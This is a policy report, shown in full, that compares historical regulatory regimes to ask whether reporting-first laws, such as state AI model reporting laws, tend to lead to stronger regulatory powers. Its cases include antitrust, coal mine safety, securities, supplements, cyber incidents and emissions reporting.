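The Bureau's next report accused Standard Oil of "substantial monopolization" over 25 years, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Black Virginia's *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907). The FTC credits the Bureau's investigation with making the government's case against the company easier. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil. The remedy disappointed critics because the same shareholders received stock in all the successor companies, and the total value of that stock rose 47% within a year.

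### Asking for more power

The Bureau asked for binding powers of its own almost at once. In 1904 its first commissioner, James Garfield, suggested that companies should need a federal licence to trade across state lines. His successor, Herbert Knox Smith, was less sure, and in 1907 suggested that publicity might be enough without licensing. Captain Galton, who also ran an information agency, had come to a similar view at the Board of Trade.

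Roosevelt tried anyway, with a 1908 bill that would have let companies register voluntarily with the Bureau and submit their contracts and mergers, which the Bureau could disapprove. In return, registered companies would have gained protection for their existing arrangements after a year. The bill met intense opposition, and Roosevelt soon backed down.

By then the Bureau was also uncomfortably close to some of the companies it studied. In 1905 Garfield had arranged a meeting at which Roosevelt and the head of U.S. Steel reached a "gentlemen's agreement" that gave the company a chance to correct problems without a court order. The financier J. P. Morgan had organized U.S. Steel, and the agreement later covered another Morgan company, International Harvester. When the attorney general considered suing Harvester in 1907, Smith raised the "practical question" that Morgan's interests supported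 the administration's policy. Roosevelt then told the attorney general not to sue without his approval. This looks like the beginning of capture, although the president was as responsible as the Bureau.

### From publicity to orders

The FTC grew out of a dispute over antitrust law, not a disaster. In the 1911 Standard Oil case, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law prohibited only unreasonable restraints on trade, and critics feared that judges would excuse too much. All three main candidates in the 1912 presidential election had a plan for dealing with monopolies. Woodrow Wilson, who won, had promised to define each offence precisely in law rather than give broad discretion to "a smug lot of experts".

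In January 1914 Wilson asked Congress for those definitions and for a new commission to supply information and publicity. The House version was a slightly larger Bureau of Corporations, independent of the president. It could demand annual reports from companies and publish its findings. Representative Harry Covington, speaking for the bill, promised "pitiless publicity". Victor Murdock, who led the small Progressive Party group, answered that the commission could go hunting in the trust jungle only "with a camera", meaning that it could expose the trusts but not act against them.

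Frederic Stevens, the bill's main Republican supporter, made almost the same argument for a reporting-first law that people make about AI. He argued that the commission would start by studying difficult questions, such as which agreements between companies were harmful, and would eventually become a real regulator. He thought most members would reject the bill if they expected it to stay as it was. Murdock proposed giving the commission power to issue orders from the start, but the House rejected his amendment by 49 votes to 14.

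The power to issue orders came within months anyway, because of political pressure rather than the success of a weak commission. Wilson's precise definitions were in trouble because small businesses feared that the criminal penalties would fall on them, the economy was in recession and elections were approaching. On May 21 George Rublee, a lawyer and unpaid adviser, and the reformer Louis Brandeis met Wilson. Rublee persuaded Wilson to support a commission that could act against unfair competition in general. The Senate took up a bill with this power on June 13, eight days after the House had passed its weaker version.

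The final Act, in September 1914, let the FTC order companies to stop "unfair methods of competition". Its third section, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Federal Trade Commission* (1914), transferred the Bureau of Corporations' staff and unfinished inquiries to the FTC. Until 1938, if a company ignored an FTC order, the commission could only ask a court for an injunction. Wilson's attorney general, James McReynolds, had doubted that the commission was constitutional. He then joined the Supreme Court, where he voted wholly or largely against the FTC in all of its first eight cases.

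The Bureau deserves some of the credit for the FTC. Its 1904 report proposed regulating companies' "methods of competition", and Garfield and Smith helped draft the Progressive Party bill that Murdock put forward. The Bureau also gave the FTC a trained staff. But the election and the failure of Wilson's first plan largely determined the timing. The FTC's power to issue orders also differed from the licensing system the Bureau had asked for. The Bureau's 11 years of reports made a strong commission easier to set up, but they probably would not have produced one without Rublee and an anxious Wilson.

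### Coal mines before 1952

In coal mining, by contrast, explosions drove most of the big changes. More than 2,000 Americans died in coal mining every year from 1905 to 1910, including 3,242 in 1907, according to *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), today's federal regulator. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, the Bureau's safety role was limited to research and investigation, and it had no authority to inspect mines. Its engineers had no legal right to enter a mine for the next 30 years, during which nearly 60,000 people died in coal mining.

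In May 1941, Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines. Deaths in the mines had risen from 1,078 in 1939 to 1,388 in 1940, which may have helped the law to pass. The inspectors could examine conditions and recommend improvements, but mine owners were free to ignore the recommendations.

From June 1946 to March 1947, the federal government enforced a safety code in the unionized coal mines, which it had seized, according to Henderson (1977), a dissertation sceptical of safety regulation. The code lapsed when federal control of the mines ended. In 1947 an explosion at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 miners. Congress passed the first federal safety standards for coal mines that year, but inspectors could only notify the owner and the state of violations, and the standards expired after a year.

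On December 21, 1951, an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners. A month later Truman (1952) wrote to the leaders of Congress that most of the recent deaths "could surely have been avoided" if the government could have enforced its standards. He enclosed a report on the disaster by the Secretary of the Interior, whose department included the Bureau of Mines. The Secretary thought the bills already before Congress should go further.

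President Harry Truman signed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act on July 16, 1952, less than seven months after the explosion. The Bureau could now order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. The Act also set mandatory standards for underground mines and required yearly inspections of many of them. But owners faced penalties only for disobeying an order to withdraw miners or keeping inspectors out, not for breaking a standard.

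Truman criticized the law when he signed it. He said it dealt only with major disasters from five causes, such as explosions, fires and floods, and that such disasters had caused about 7% of coal-mining deaths in the previous 20 years (Truman Library, 1952). The law exempted mines with fewer than 15 underground workers. It also let owners keep some dangerous electrical equipment for years, because Congress wanted to spare the industry the cost. Truman listed these defects so that the public would not be "misled" into thinking that Congress had solved the problem.

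The Act's narrowness shows a drawback of legislating after disasters. The disasters at Centralia and West Frankfort had each killed more than 100 people at once, so Congress wrote a law about accidents like those. Far more miners died alone or in small groups, but their deaths rarely made national news.

### The 1969 Act

Congress extended the law to small underground mines in 1966. In November 1968, an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. People across the country followed the disaster on television, and miners were also angry about black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. *A Scourge Returns*, an article on the disease, credits a miners' strike with helping to win the next law, which President Richard Nixon signed on December 30, 1969.

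The new law gave inspectors most of what the 1952 Act had left out. It required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine, according to MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed*. It also made fines mandatory for all violations and allowed criminal charges against owners who knowingly broke the rules. Other provisions limited coal dust and provided benefits to miners with black lung.

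Counts of fatal accidents had missed most of the harm from black lung because the disease kills slowly, so the 1969 Act added a voluntary programme of chest X-rays as a new source of information. In the early 1970s, black lung affected about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years.

The Bureau of Mines kept its new powers only until 1973, when the Secretary of the Interior moved safety enforcement to a separate agency to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Bureau was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources, which gave it a reason to go easy on mine owners.

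### Did weak powers delay stronger ones?

The table uses MSHA's yearly figures to show average deaths at each stage. It leaves out 1941 and 1952, when the law changed partway through the year.

| Years | Main federal powers over coal mines | Deaths per year | Deaths per 1,000 miners per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1910 | None in the states | 2,274 | 3.7 |
| 1911–1940 | Research and investigation | 1,982 | 2.9 |
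| 1942–1951 | Right to enter and inspect | 1,043 | 2.2 |
| 1953–1969 | Limited enforcement | 324 | 1.6 |
| 1970–1979 | Frequent inspections and mandatory fines | 155 | 0.8 |

Deaths fell at every stage, but the laws were not the only reason. The number of miners fell from about 547,000 in 1941 to 133,000 in 1969, which alone would have cut deaths sharply. The death rate was already falling before inspectors could enter mines. The last figure also makes the 1969 Act look slightly more effective than it was, because MSHA began including office workers in 1973.

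The 1952 Act looks weakest. In its first five full years, 1953 to 1957, about 1.6 of every 1,000 miners died each year. From 1965 to 1969 the rate was slightly higher, at nearly 1.8. In *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980) used statistics to look for breaks in the long-term trend and found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate. They do not credit the 1952 Act with a reduction.

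Surprisingly, the 1941 law, which gave inspectors only a right of entry, did more good than the 1952 law, which had some enforcement behind it. Perhaps owners fixed hazards once an outsider had recorded them, or perhaps the temporary safety code of 1946–47 accounts for some of the improvement. The 1941 law also applied to all kinds of accidents, while the 1952 enforcement powers covered only a few.

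The right of entry also helped lead to stronger powers. Inspectors spent ten years recording hazards and recommending repairs, so Truman could say that disasters had often followed their "repeated and unheeded warnings". An agency that relied on owners' reports would have found this much harder to prove. The 1952 Act kept the 1941 law as its opening part and added enforcement after it (Forbes, 1954, *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*).

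The 31-year research-only period is harder to judge as evidence that a weak law can delay a better one, because a stronger law might not have survived in court. As late as 1936, the Supreme Court struck down federal rules on coal miners' wages and hours because it considered mining a local activity. The Court had abandoned that view by 1941, the year Congress gave inspectors the right of entry.

The 1952 Act is the best evidence that a weak law can delay a stronger one. It let Congress respond to West Frankfort while doing little about 93% of coal-mining deaths, and thorough reform took another 17 years. But Congress had refused Truman's request for a stronger law, so the alternative in 1952 may have been no law at all. Supporters of a stronger law might have had to wait for another disaster anyway.

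### Investment advisers

An investment adviser charges clients for recommending stocks and bonds or for managing their money. The bill described in Cole (1940), *Investment Company Act of 1940 and Investment Advisers Act of 1940*, was meant to provide for the "registration and regulation" of advisers, but Congress provided much more registration than regulation. Advisers had to register with the SEC and could not defraud their clients. The SEC could refuse to register people with certain convictions or court orders against them. It had no general power to examine an adviser's books, so it could easily miss a fraud until a client complained.

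The SEC soon learned how little information a register gave it. SEC (1945), a study of two advisers' cases, describes how an official tried several times in September 1941 to make a routine inspection of Albert Atkinson's books, but Atkinson was always out. He was registered as both an adviser and a broker, someone who buys and sells securities for customers. When the official finally reached him, Atkinson claimed to work only as an adviser, with five or six clients who each paid $5,000 a year. This mattered because the SEC could inspect brokers' books but not advisers'.

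Congress closed this gap 15 years after the study with *Public Law 86-750* (1960), which made advisers keep records, provide the reports that the SEC required and submit to inspections. The law also expanded the list of offences for which advisers could lose their registration, adding embezzlement and misappropriating clients' money. It let the SEC write rules to define and prevent fraud, so the agency no longer had to argue about dishonest practices case by case.

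No single scandal seems to have forced these changes. The SEC had wanted them for years, and the gap was easy to explain to lawmakers because the agency already inspected brokers, and advisers could do similar damage. Of the three regulators, the SEC best fits the hope that an agency will learn what powers it lacks and then get them. But Congress had already accepted that the SEC should regulate much of the securities industry, an advantage the Bureau of Mines lacked in 1910.

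### Private funds

The SEC had to start again with hedge funds and other private funds, which pool money from wealthy people and institutions. The 1940 Act let advisers with fewer than 15 clients avoid registration if they did not offer their services to the public. A fund counted as one client, however many investors it had. An adviser could therefore manage billions of dollars through a few funds without registering, and the SEC often did not know how many funds there were or what they owned.

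In 2004 the SEC tried to fix this itself by adopting a rule that counted each investor in a fund as a client, which pushed most hedge fund advisers over the limit. Phillip Goldstein, a fund manager, sued. In *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule, so the SEC could not give itself the power to gather information by redefining "client". The court reasoned that an adviser works for the fund and not for each investor, whose interests may differ from the fund's.

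The financial crisis of 2008 gave Congress a reason to grant the power directly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the 15-client exemption and required most large private fund advisers to register. It also let the SEC collect confidential information about funds' debts, investments and trading, to help regulators spot dangers to the whole financial system. Advisers began filing this information on the new Form PF in 2012.

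The SEC kept adding to these reports. In May 2023 it adopted a rule requiring large hedge fund advisers to report certain events, such as extraordinary losses, within 72 hours. New York and Illinois chose the same deadline for AI incidents, but the hedge fund rule covers signs of trouble as well as disasters that have already happened.

The SEC had less success when it tried to change how private funds treat their investors. In August 2023 it adopted rules that restricted special deals for favoured investors and limited some of the costs advisers could pass on to their funds. The rules also required yearly audits and quarterly statements of fees and performance. Industry groups sued, and in June 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down all of the rules in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*.

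The SEC had relied on two powers. One came from a passage that Dodd-Frank had added to the Advisers Act, but the court held that it protected retail customers, not investors in private funds. The other was the power to prevent fraud, which Congress had granted in 1960. The court found that the SEC had not shown a close enough connection between fraud and the practices it wanted to restrict. The court struck down even the requirement to send quarterly statements, which only made advisers disclose information to their own investors.

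Private fund regulation therefore expanded only in its reporting requirements. Once Congress had clearly authorized reporting to the SEC, the agency could demand more and faster reports, but the information it collected gave it no additional authority over the funds themselves. New York's AI office could face the same obstacle if it tried to set safety standards for models.

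## Which reporting regimes stayed weak or were withdrawn?

Railway and mine inspectors are well documented partly because they became powerful. A history of only such cases would make reporting-first laws look more promising than they are. In six more recent regimes, the reports never led to lasting control over the reported activity.

| Regime | Reporting began | What happened next | Where the chain broke |
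|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary supplements (US) | 2007 | More reports, but still no approval before sale | Uninformative reports, weak constituency |
| Nanomaterials (UK and US) | 2006 and 2008, voluntarily | A one-time US reporting rule in 2017 | Too few reports |
| Office of Financial Research (US) | 2010 | Nine years to its first regular data rule | No constituency |
| Cyber incidents (US) | Law passed in 2022 | No final rule by November 2026 | Industry resistance, lack of capacity |
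| Greenhouse gases (US) | 2010 | Proposal to end most reporting | Change of government |
| AI models above 10²⁶ operations (US) | 2024 | Order revoked in January 2025 | Change of government |

### Dietary supplements

An American company can sell a new vitamin pill or herbal extract without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe. Under a 1994 law, the FDA has to prove that a supplement is dangerous before banning it. A company that uses an ingredient new to the market must usually notify the agency 75 days before selling the product, but doesn't need approval.

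The problem with this arrangement became obvious with ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss. Metabolife, a leading seller, had more than 14,000 records of customers' health complaints but did not give them to the FDA until 2002. The next year Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died after taking ephedra, and the FDA banned it in 2004.

In December 2006, Congress passed a law giving companies 15 business days to tell the FDA after they learn of a serious adverse event, such as a death, a hospital stay or a birth defect. Part of the industry wanted this. The American Herbal Products Association, a trade group, had petitioned for a reporting system in 2003, according to New Hope Network's *AHPA offers its two cents on GAO report*. Senator Orrin Hatch, who had helped write the 1994 law, sponsored the new one. Supporters like these saw reporting as a way to repair the industry's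 reputation without requiring approval before sale.

The first step in the chain went fairly well. Companies' mandatory reports rose from 689 in 2008 to 2,040 in 2011, according to Nutritional Outlook's *GAO Reports FDA Increased AER Inspections, Enforcement*, while consumers sent in about 461 a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 6,307 reports in those four years, 71% of them from industry. But GAO (2013) found that many cases might be reaching only poison centres, which received over 1,000 more supplement reports than the FDA did from 2008 to 2010.

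FDA officials suspected widespread under-reporting by supplement companies, according to HBW Insight's *FDA Needs To Track Actions Built On Supplement AERs*. Some companies may have broken the law, but most complaints also fall outside the reporting requirement, which covers only serious events. *Serious Adverse Events Reported with Dietary Supplement Use in the United States* examined 41,121 cases that supplement sellers had received over two and a half years and classed 203 as serious, or about one in 200. Companies don't have to send the FDA the milder complaints, though they must keep records that inspectors can ask to see. The FDA could therefore miss a pattern of mild liver problems until a case became serious enough to report.

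The second step went much worse. The FDA judged the link between product and illness "certain" in only 3% of cases, and in 67% it had too little information to judge, according to Natural Products Insider's *Are Dietary Supplement Firms Underreporting AERs*. Officials told the auditors that reports often left out details such as the patient's other illnesses and allergies. The 3% is not very surprising, since "certain" is a demanding standard, but the 67% is more worrying because those reports couldn't help to clear a product either. GAO also recommended that the FDA track how often it used the reports to take action.

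In 2009, little more than a year after reporting began, GAO recommended that the FDA seek authority to make supplement companies identify themselves, list all their products and report milder adverse events too. All three are information powers, and the first two are about as basic as registration. Congress did not adopt the product list. Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill to require one in 2022, but it failed in that Congress.

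The FDA did gain one important binding power in this period, but not because of supplement reports. In January 2011, after outbreaks of food poisoning from spinach, peanut products and eggs, Congress let it order recalls of food, a category that legally includes supplements. In 2013 doctors in Hawaii warned of a cluster of liver injuries among people who had taken a supplement called OxyElite Pro. The FDA invoked the new power, and the maker agreed to a recall.

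Supplement users who fall ill are scattered, many never learn what caused their illness, and they have no organization comparable to the miners' union. The industry is organized, and its customers have often supported it against the FDA.

### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Companies put them in sunscreens, paints, tyres and electronics. A substance can behave differently at this scale, so tests of its ordinary form may not show whether the nanoscale form is safe. In the mid-2000s regulators did not know which companies were making nanomaterials, or how much, and they began by asking companies to report voluntarily.

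The British government ran a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials from September 2006 to September 2008 and received about a dozen submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a similar programme in January 2008 and ended it in December 2009. In the first year, 29 companies described 123 materials, which the EPA estimated left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Only four companies signed up to develop new safety data in a second part of the programme.

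This voluntary scheme is the clearest failure of reporting as a first step in oversight. Companies lost nothing by staying out, while taking part used staff time, risked leaking trade secrets and gave officials a reason to look at their products more closely. The few submissions were also a poor sample, because companies with worrying results had the most reason not to volunteer.

The EPA then took seven years to replace the voluntary programme with a mandatory one. Its January 2017 rule required companies to report each nanomaterial once, giving its uses, the quantities produced and what they already knew about its hazards, but did not require new tests. Officials can learn from a one-time report what a company was producing when it filed, but not whether output later grew.

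France made reporting mandatory without trying a voluntary scheme first. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year have had to declare it annually or face a fine. In the first year they filed more than 3,400 declarations, covering about 500,000 tonnes. The French and British figures aren't directly comparable, because French distributors file too and several companies may declare the same material, but these differences in counting can't explain so large a gap.

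The French register then had the same problem as the FDA. When the French health and safety agency, Anses, reviewed the register in 2020, it found much of the information incomplete or of poor quality. France's best-known restriction in this field, its suspension of the food colouring titanium dioxide from 2020, followed a study in rats and a scientific review, and this independent research did more to bring it about than the mandatory reports did.

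The American failure had limited consequences because the EPA already had some binding powers. It could review new chemicals before production and require protective equipment for workers, and it did both for carbon nanotubes. But in 2008 it decided that a nanoscale form of a chemical already on its inventory was not a new chemical, which exempted many materials from this review. No disaster has since forced Congress to reconsider. That is fine if the materials are mostly safe, but the voluntary programmes collected too little information to show whether they are.

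### The Office of Financial Research

The Office of Financial Research had much stronger legal powers. Congress created it within the Treasury in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which also extended SEC reporting to private funds. During the 2008 crisis, officials could not see which firms owed what to whom, so the office was meant to collect that information for a council of the main financial regulators. It could write rules on data reporting and subpoena data from financial companies, but it could not order a bank or fund to take less risk.

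The office was slow to use these powers. It had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2013. Its first rule requiring regular data reporting came in February 2019, nearly nine years after its creation. That rule covered part of the repo market, in which firms borrow cash for short periods against securities such as government bonds. A rule for another large part followed in May 2024. Before that, the office had relied on voluntary pilot projects. There is no public record of it using its subpoena power.

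The office had reasonable grounds for caution. Other regulators already collected much of the data, and the office had to coordinate with them before making its own demands. A subpoena would also have damaged relations with companies whose help it needed to understand the data, but the threat of a subpoena loses force if officials never issue one.

The office met strong resistance when it did produce an analysis with implications for regulation, a 2013 study of how large asset managers could threaten financial stability. The industry attacked the study's data and reasoning, and the criticism of the data had merit, since the study itself acknowledged large gaps. The SEC took the unusual step of inviting public comments on the study. The next year the council, which could place individual firms under stricter supervision, turned its attention from asset managers as firms to their products and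 activities. If agencies win power through a reputation for expertise, as Carpenter argues, this was a serious setback for the office.

The office's funding was also vulnerable, although it comes from fees on the largest financial firms rather than yearly votes in Congress. The Treasury still has a say over the office's spending. The first Trump administration cut the budget by about a quarter, to roughly $75 million a year, and in 2018 the office laid off about 40 people. In June 2025 Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee tried to end its funding through a budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision broke the rules for such bills.

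The office made little use of the information powers it had. This is a more telling problem than its lack of binding powers, since its designers never meant it to become a regulator. It had few allies to press it to do more. Banks paid for it, other agencies guarded their own data, and most of the public had never heard of it. New York's AI office will have the same kind of funding and could end up equally isolated.

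### Cyber-incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) followed two cyberattacks, a sequence Kingdon and Birkland would have predicted. Hackers had broken into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, and in May 2021 an attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages on the East Coast. President Joe Biden signed the law in March 2022. Organizations that run critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, would have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

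More than four and a half years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the organizations it was meant to cover still did not have to report incidents to CISA. Congress had left CISA to decide by regulation which organizations and incidents the law would cover. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a further delay to September. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA had just introduced a more detailed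 form for voluntary reports, but only federal civilian agencies were required to report to it.

Industry resistance explains much of the delay. The proposal would have covered an estimated 316,244 organizations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Companies objected to that number and to overlap with other federal reporting rules. They also argued that the definition of an incident was so broad that it would flood CISA with trivial reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. These objections had some merit, because CISA would have had to read all those reports, and a hospital could have had to fill in several agencies' forms in the middle of an attack.

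CISA planned public meetings on the rule for March and April 2026, but a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding forced it to postpone them until June. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was also trying to rebuild its workforce while it finished the rule. The White House was concerned with making the rule fit existing requirements, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

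The process therefore broke down before any private company had to file a report. The disasters of 2020 and 2021 created enough pressure to pass a law, but that pressure faded during the long argument over details. Companies that had lost the vote in Congress got more chances to influence the result, in comments on the proposal, then at the meetings, and finally during the White House review.

California avoided this by writing its definitions into SB 53, so its duties took effect three months after Newsom signed the bill. But this also meant the state could not adjust the reporting trigger when the trigger did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. State AI officials also have a much easier job in one respect, because they have to keep track of a few frontier developers rather than 316,244 organizations.

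CIRCIA generally bars officials from using a company's report to take enforcement action against it, but lets them use what they learn from reports to write new cybersecurity regulations. This could help reports lead to stronger rules, though nobody knows yet whether the compromise works.

### Greenhouse gas reporting

The EPA's greenhouse gas programme got much further than the others, and officials could understand the data it collected. Congress called for it in a spending law for 2008, and data collection began in 2010. About 8,200 large emitters report every year, and the EPA used their data to compile the world's most complete national inventory of emissions, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026).

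The reports also contributed to binding measures. In 2020 Congress ordered a reduction in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the EPA used companies' earlier reports to help divide up the shrinking allowances. In 2022 Congress created a fee on excess methane from oil and gas facilities, which was to start at $900 a tonne and be based on the emissions they reported. On the evidence available in 2022, this programme would have counted as a success for the reporting-first strategy.

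After the change of government, Congress cancelled the EPA's rule for collecting the methane fee in early 2025, and in July it postponed the fee itself until 2034. In September the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emitter. For the remaining category, oil and gas, it proposed to end reporting permanently for natural gas distribution and suspend it until 2034 for the other segments (EPA, 2025).

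The EPA argued that the programme "imposes significant cost on the regulated community", according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes to Repeal Most Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements* (2025). It also argued that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", according to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*. Opponents can make the second argument against any reporting-first law, because its benefits depend largely on what people do with the information. An administration that does not intend to act on the reports can easily dismiss them as useless paperwork.

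By October 13, 2026, the EPA had still not made the proposal final, according to *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026), so the duty to report remained on paper. But the agency kept postponing the reports. In February it moved the deadline for 2025 data from March 31 to October 30, a delay that the National Association of Manufacturers had requested, according to NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. In October it moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, according to the EPA's *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (2026). Together, the delays left the public without the data for more than 11 extra months.

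Some companies wanted to keep the programme. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) found that oil and gas companies were trying to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal reporting system, which they relied on. Companies that claim tax credits for storing carbon dioxide underground also use the programme to document what they have stored. This is a limited form of policy feedback, since these companies wanted to keep the reports without the fee.

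Binding rules on greenhouse gases fared even worse than the reporting programme. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and with it all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. In September the EPA announced the repeal of most of its 2024 limits for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). Since these stronger rules were repealed first, weakness does not explain why the reporting programme was vulnerable.

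### The 2023 executive order on AI

The closest precedent for the state AI laws, an executive order Biden signed on October 30, 2023, lasted less than 15 months. Among other things, it required developers to report to the Department of Commerce on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

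The order covered a model's development as well as its release. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industrial production for national defence and demand information from companies. By late January 2024, according to the White House, the department had used the Act to compel reports from leading developers.

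In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this a regular duty. Each quarter, companies would have told the bureau about any qualifying training they were doing or planned to do in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, with 30 days to answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable right to question companies. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, so it would have avoided CIRCIA's problem of scale.

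Critics objected more to the legal basis than to the paperwork. Republican politicians argued that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act, a law meant for wars and emergencies, to regulate an ordinary commercial technology. The Act does allow surveys of industry, and the government had long used it for them, so the reporting duty was probably easier to defend legally than a licensing scheme would have been. But the Act was a poor basis for a permanent regime, because Congress had never voted on AI reporting. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order.

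President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never issued the final rule. The government has not published what the companies reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned much from it. No group with a stake in keeping the order had time to form, either. Few if any models had passed the threshold when Biden signed it, and no compliance industry had developed.

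A change of government ended this regime much faster than it weakened greenhouse gas reporting. Trump could cancel the order with a signature. The EPA had to publish a draft and consider comments, so it was still working on its proposal 13 months after announcing it. A statutory duty is even harder to remove. SB 53 has that protection within California, though Congress could override it with a federal law.

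The three state laws use the order's threshold but do not include its duty to report planned training, which was meant to give officials notice of a powerful model before it existed.

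## Can reporting change company behaviour without stronger powers?

A reporting law that never leads to stronger powers may still be worth having if having to report makes companies behave more safely. Researchers have tested this mostly on laws that require companies to disclose information to the public. Early studies of such laws on toxic pollution, stolen personal data and restaurant hygiene all found benefits, but later work has cast doubt on many of those findings.

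*Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, explains how disclosure laws are supposed to work. People have to see the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and be able to act on it, for example by buying from another company. The company then has to notice their response and decide that changing is worthwhile. If any of these steps fails, the law produces little except paperwork.

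The book also argues that disclosure rules normally decay over time, because a few organized companies bear the cost while the people who benefit are many and scattered. Rules tend to improve when organized groups represent the people who use the information, or when some of the companies gain from fuller disclosure.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A smaller leak at the company's plant in West Virginia followed eight months later. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, but set no limit on the releases. The EPA published the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

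Some companies reacted before the national figures came out. In 1988 the head of Monsanto, a chemical company, promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, cites a 1995 study by James Hamilton, which found that the first disclosure cost companies an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. It also cites a study that found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions most.

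Reported chemical releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s. They fell another 54% from 1998 to 2023, while the economy grew by 74%, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). The two figures can't simply be combined, because the list of chemicals and industries changed. Releases also rose by about 10% between 2021 and 2023, to 3.35 billion pounds, according to Borst's *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden’s term* (2025).

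Companies supply their own figures to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, and the law lets them estimate releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared plants' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops were not always matched by similar drops in the air. The inventory can also overstate pollution. It showed a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, which a ProPublica reporter investigated and found did not exist. The alarming figures had been public on the EPA's website, yet there had been no outcry. Accuracy may have improved in some cases. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found such an improvement for lead and called it a puzzle.

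Even if every number were right, it would be hard to say how much of the decline the inventory caused. The reporting duty began across the whole country at once, so researchers have no comparison group of similar factories that didn't have to report. Companies could also lower their totals by switching to chemicals not on the list.

The biggest complication is that the inventory soon contributed to binding rules. Since 1970 the EPA had regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants, partly because many observers thought such chemicals mainly endangered plant workers. The reports for 1987 made that view hard to defend. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites industry reports of about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic pollutants released into the air that year. In November 1990, a little over two years after companies filed their first reports, Congress listed 189 pollutants and required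 the EPA to make industry reduce them. Campaigns against acid rain and smog, which the same Act addressed, also helped bring about the change.

This is one of the cases where reporting contributed most quickly to stronger powers, which makes it a poor test of reporting alone. After 1990 many factories cut emissions because they had to, and some managers may have made earlier cuts because they expected the limits.

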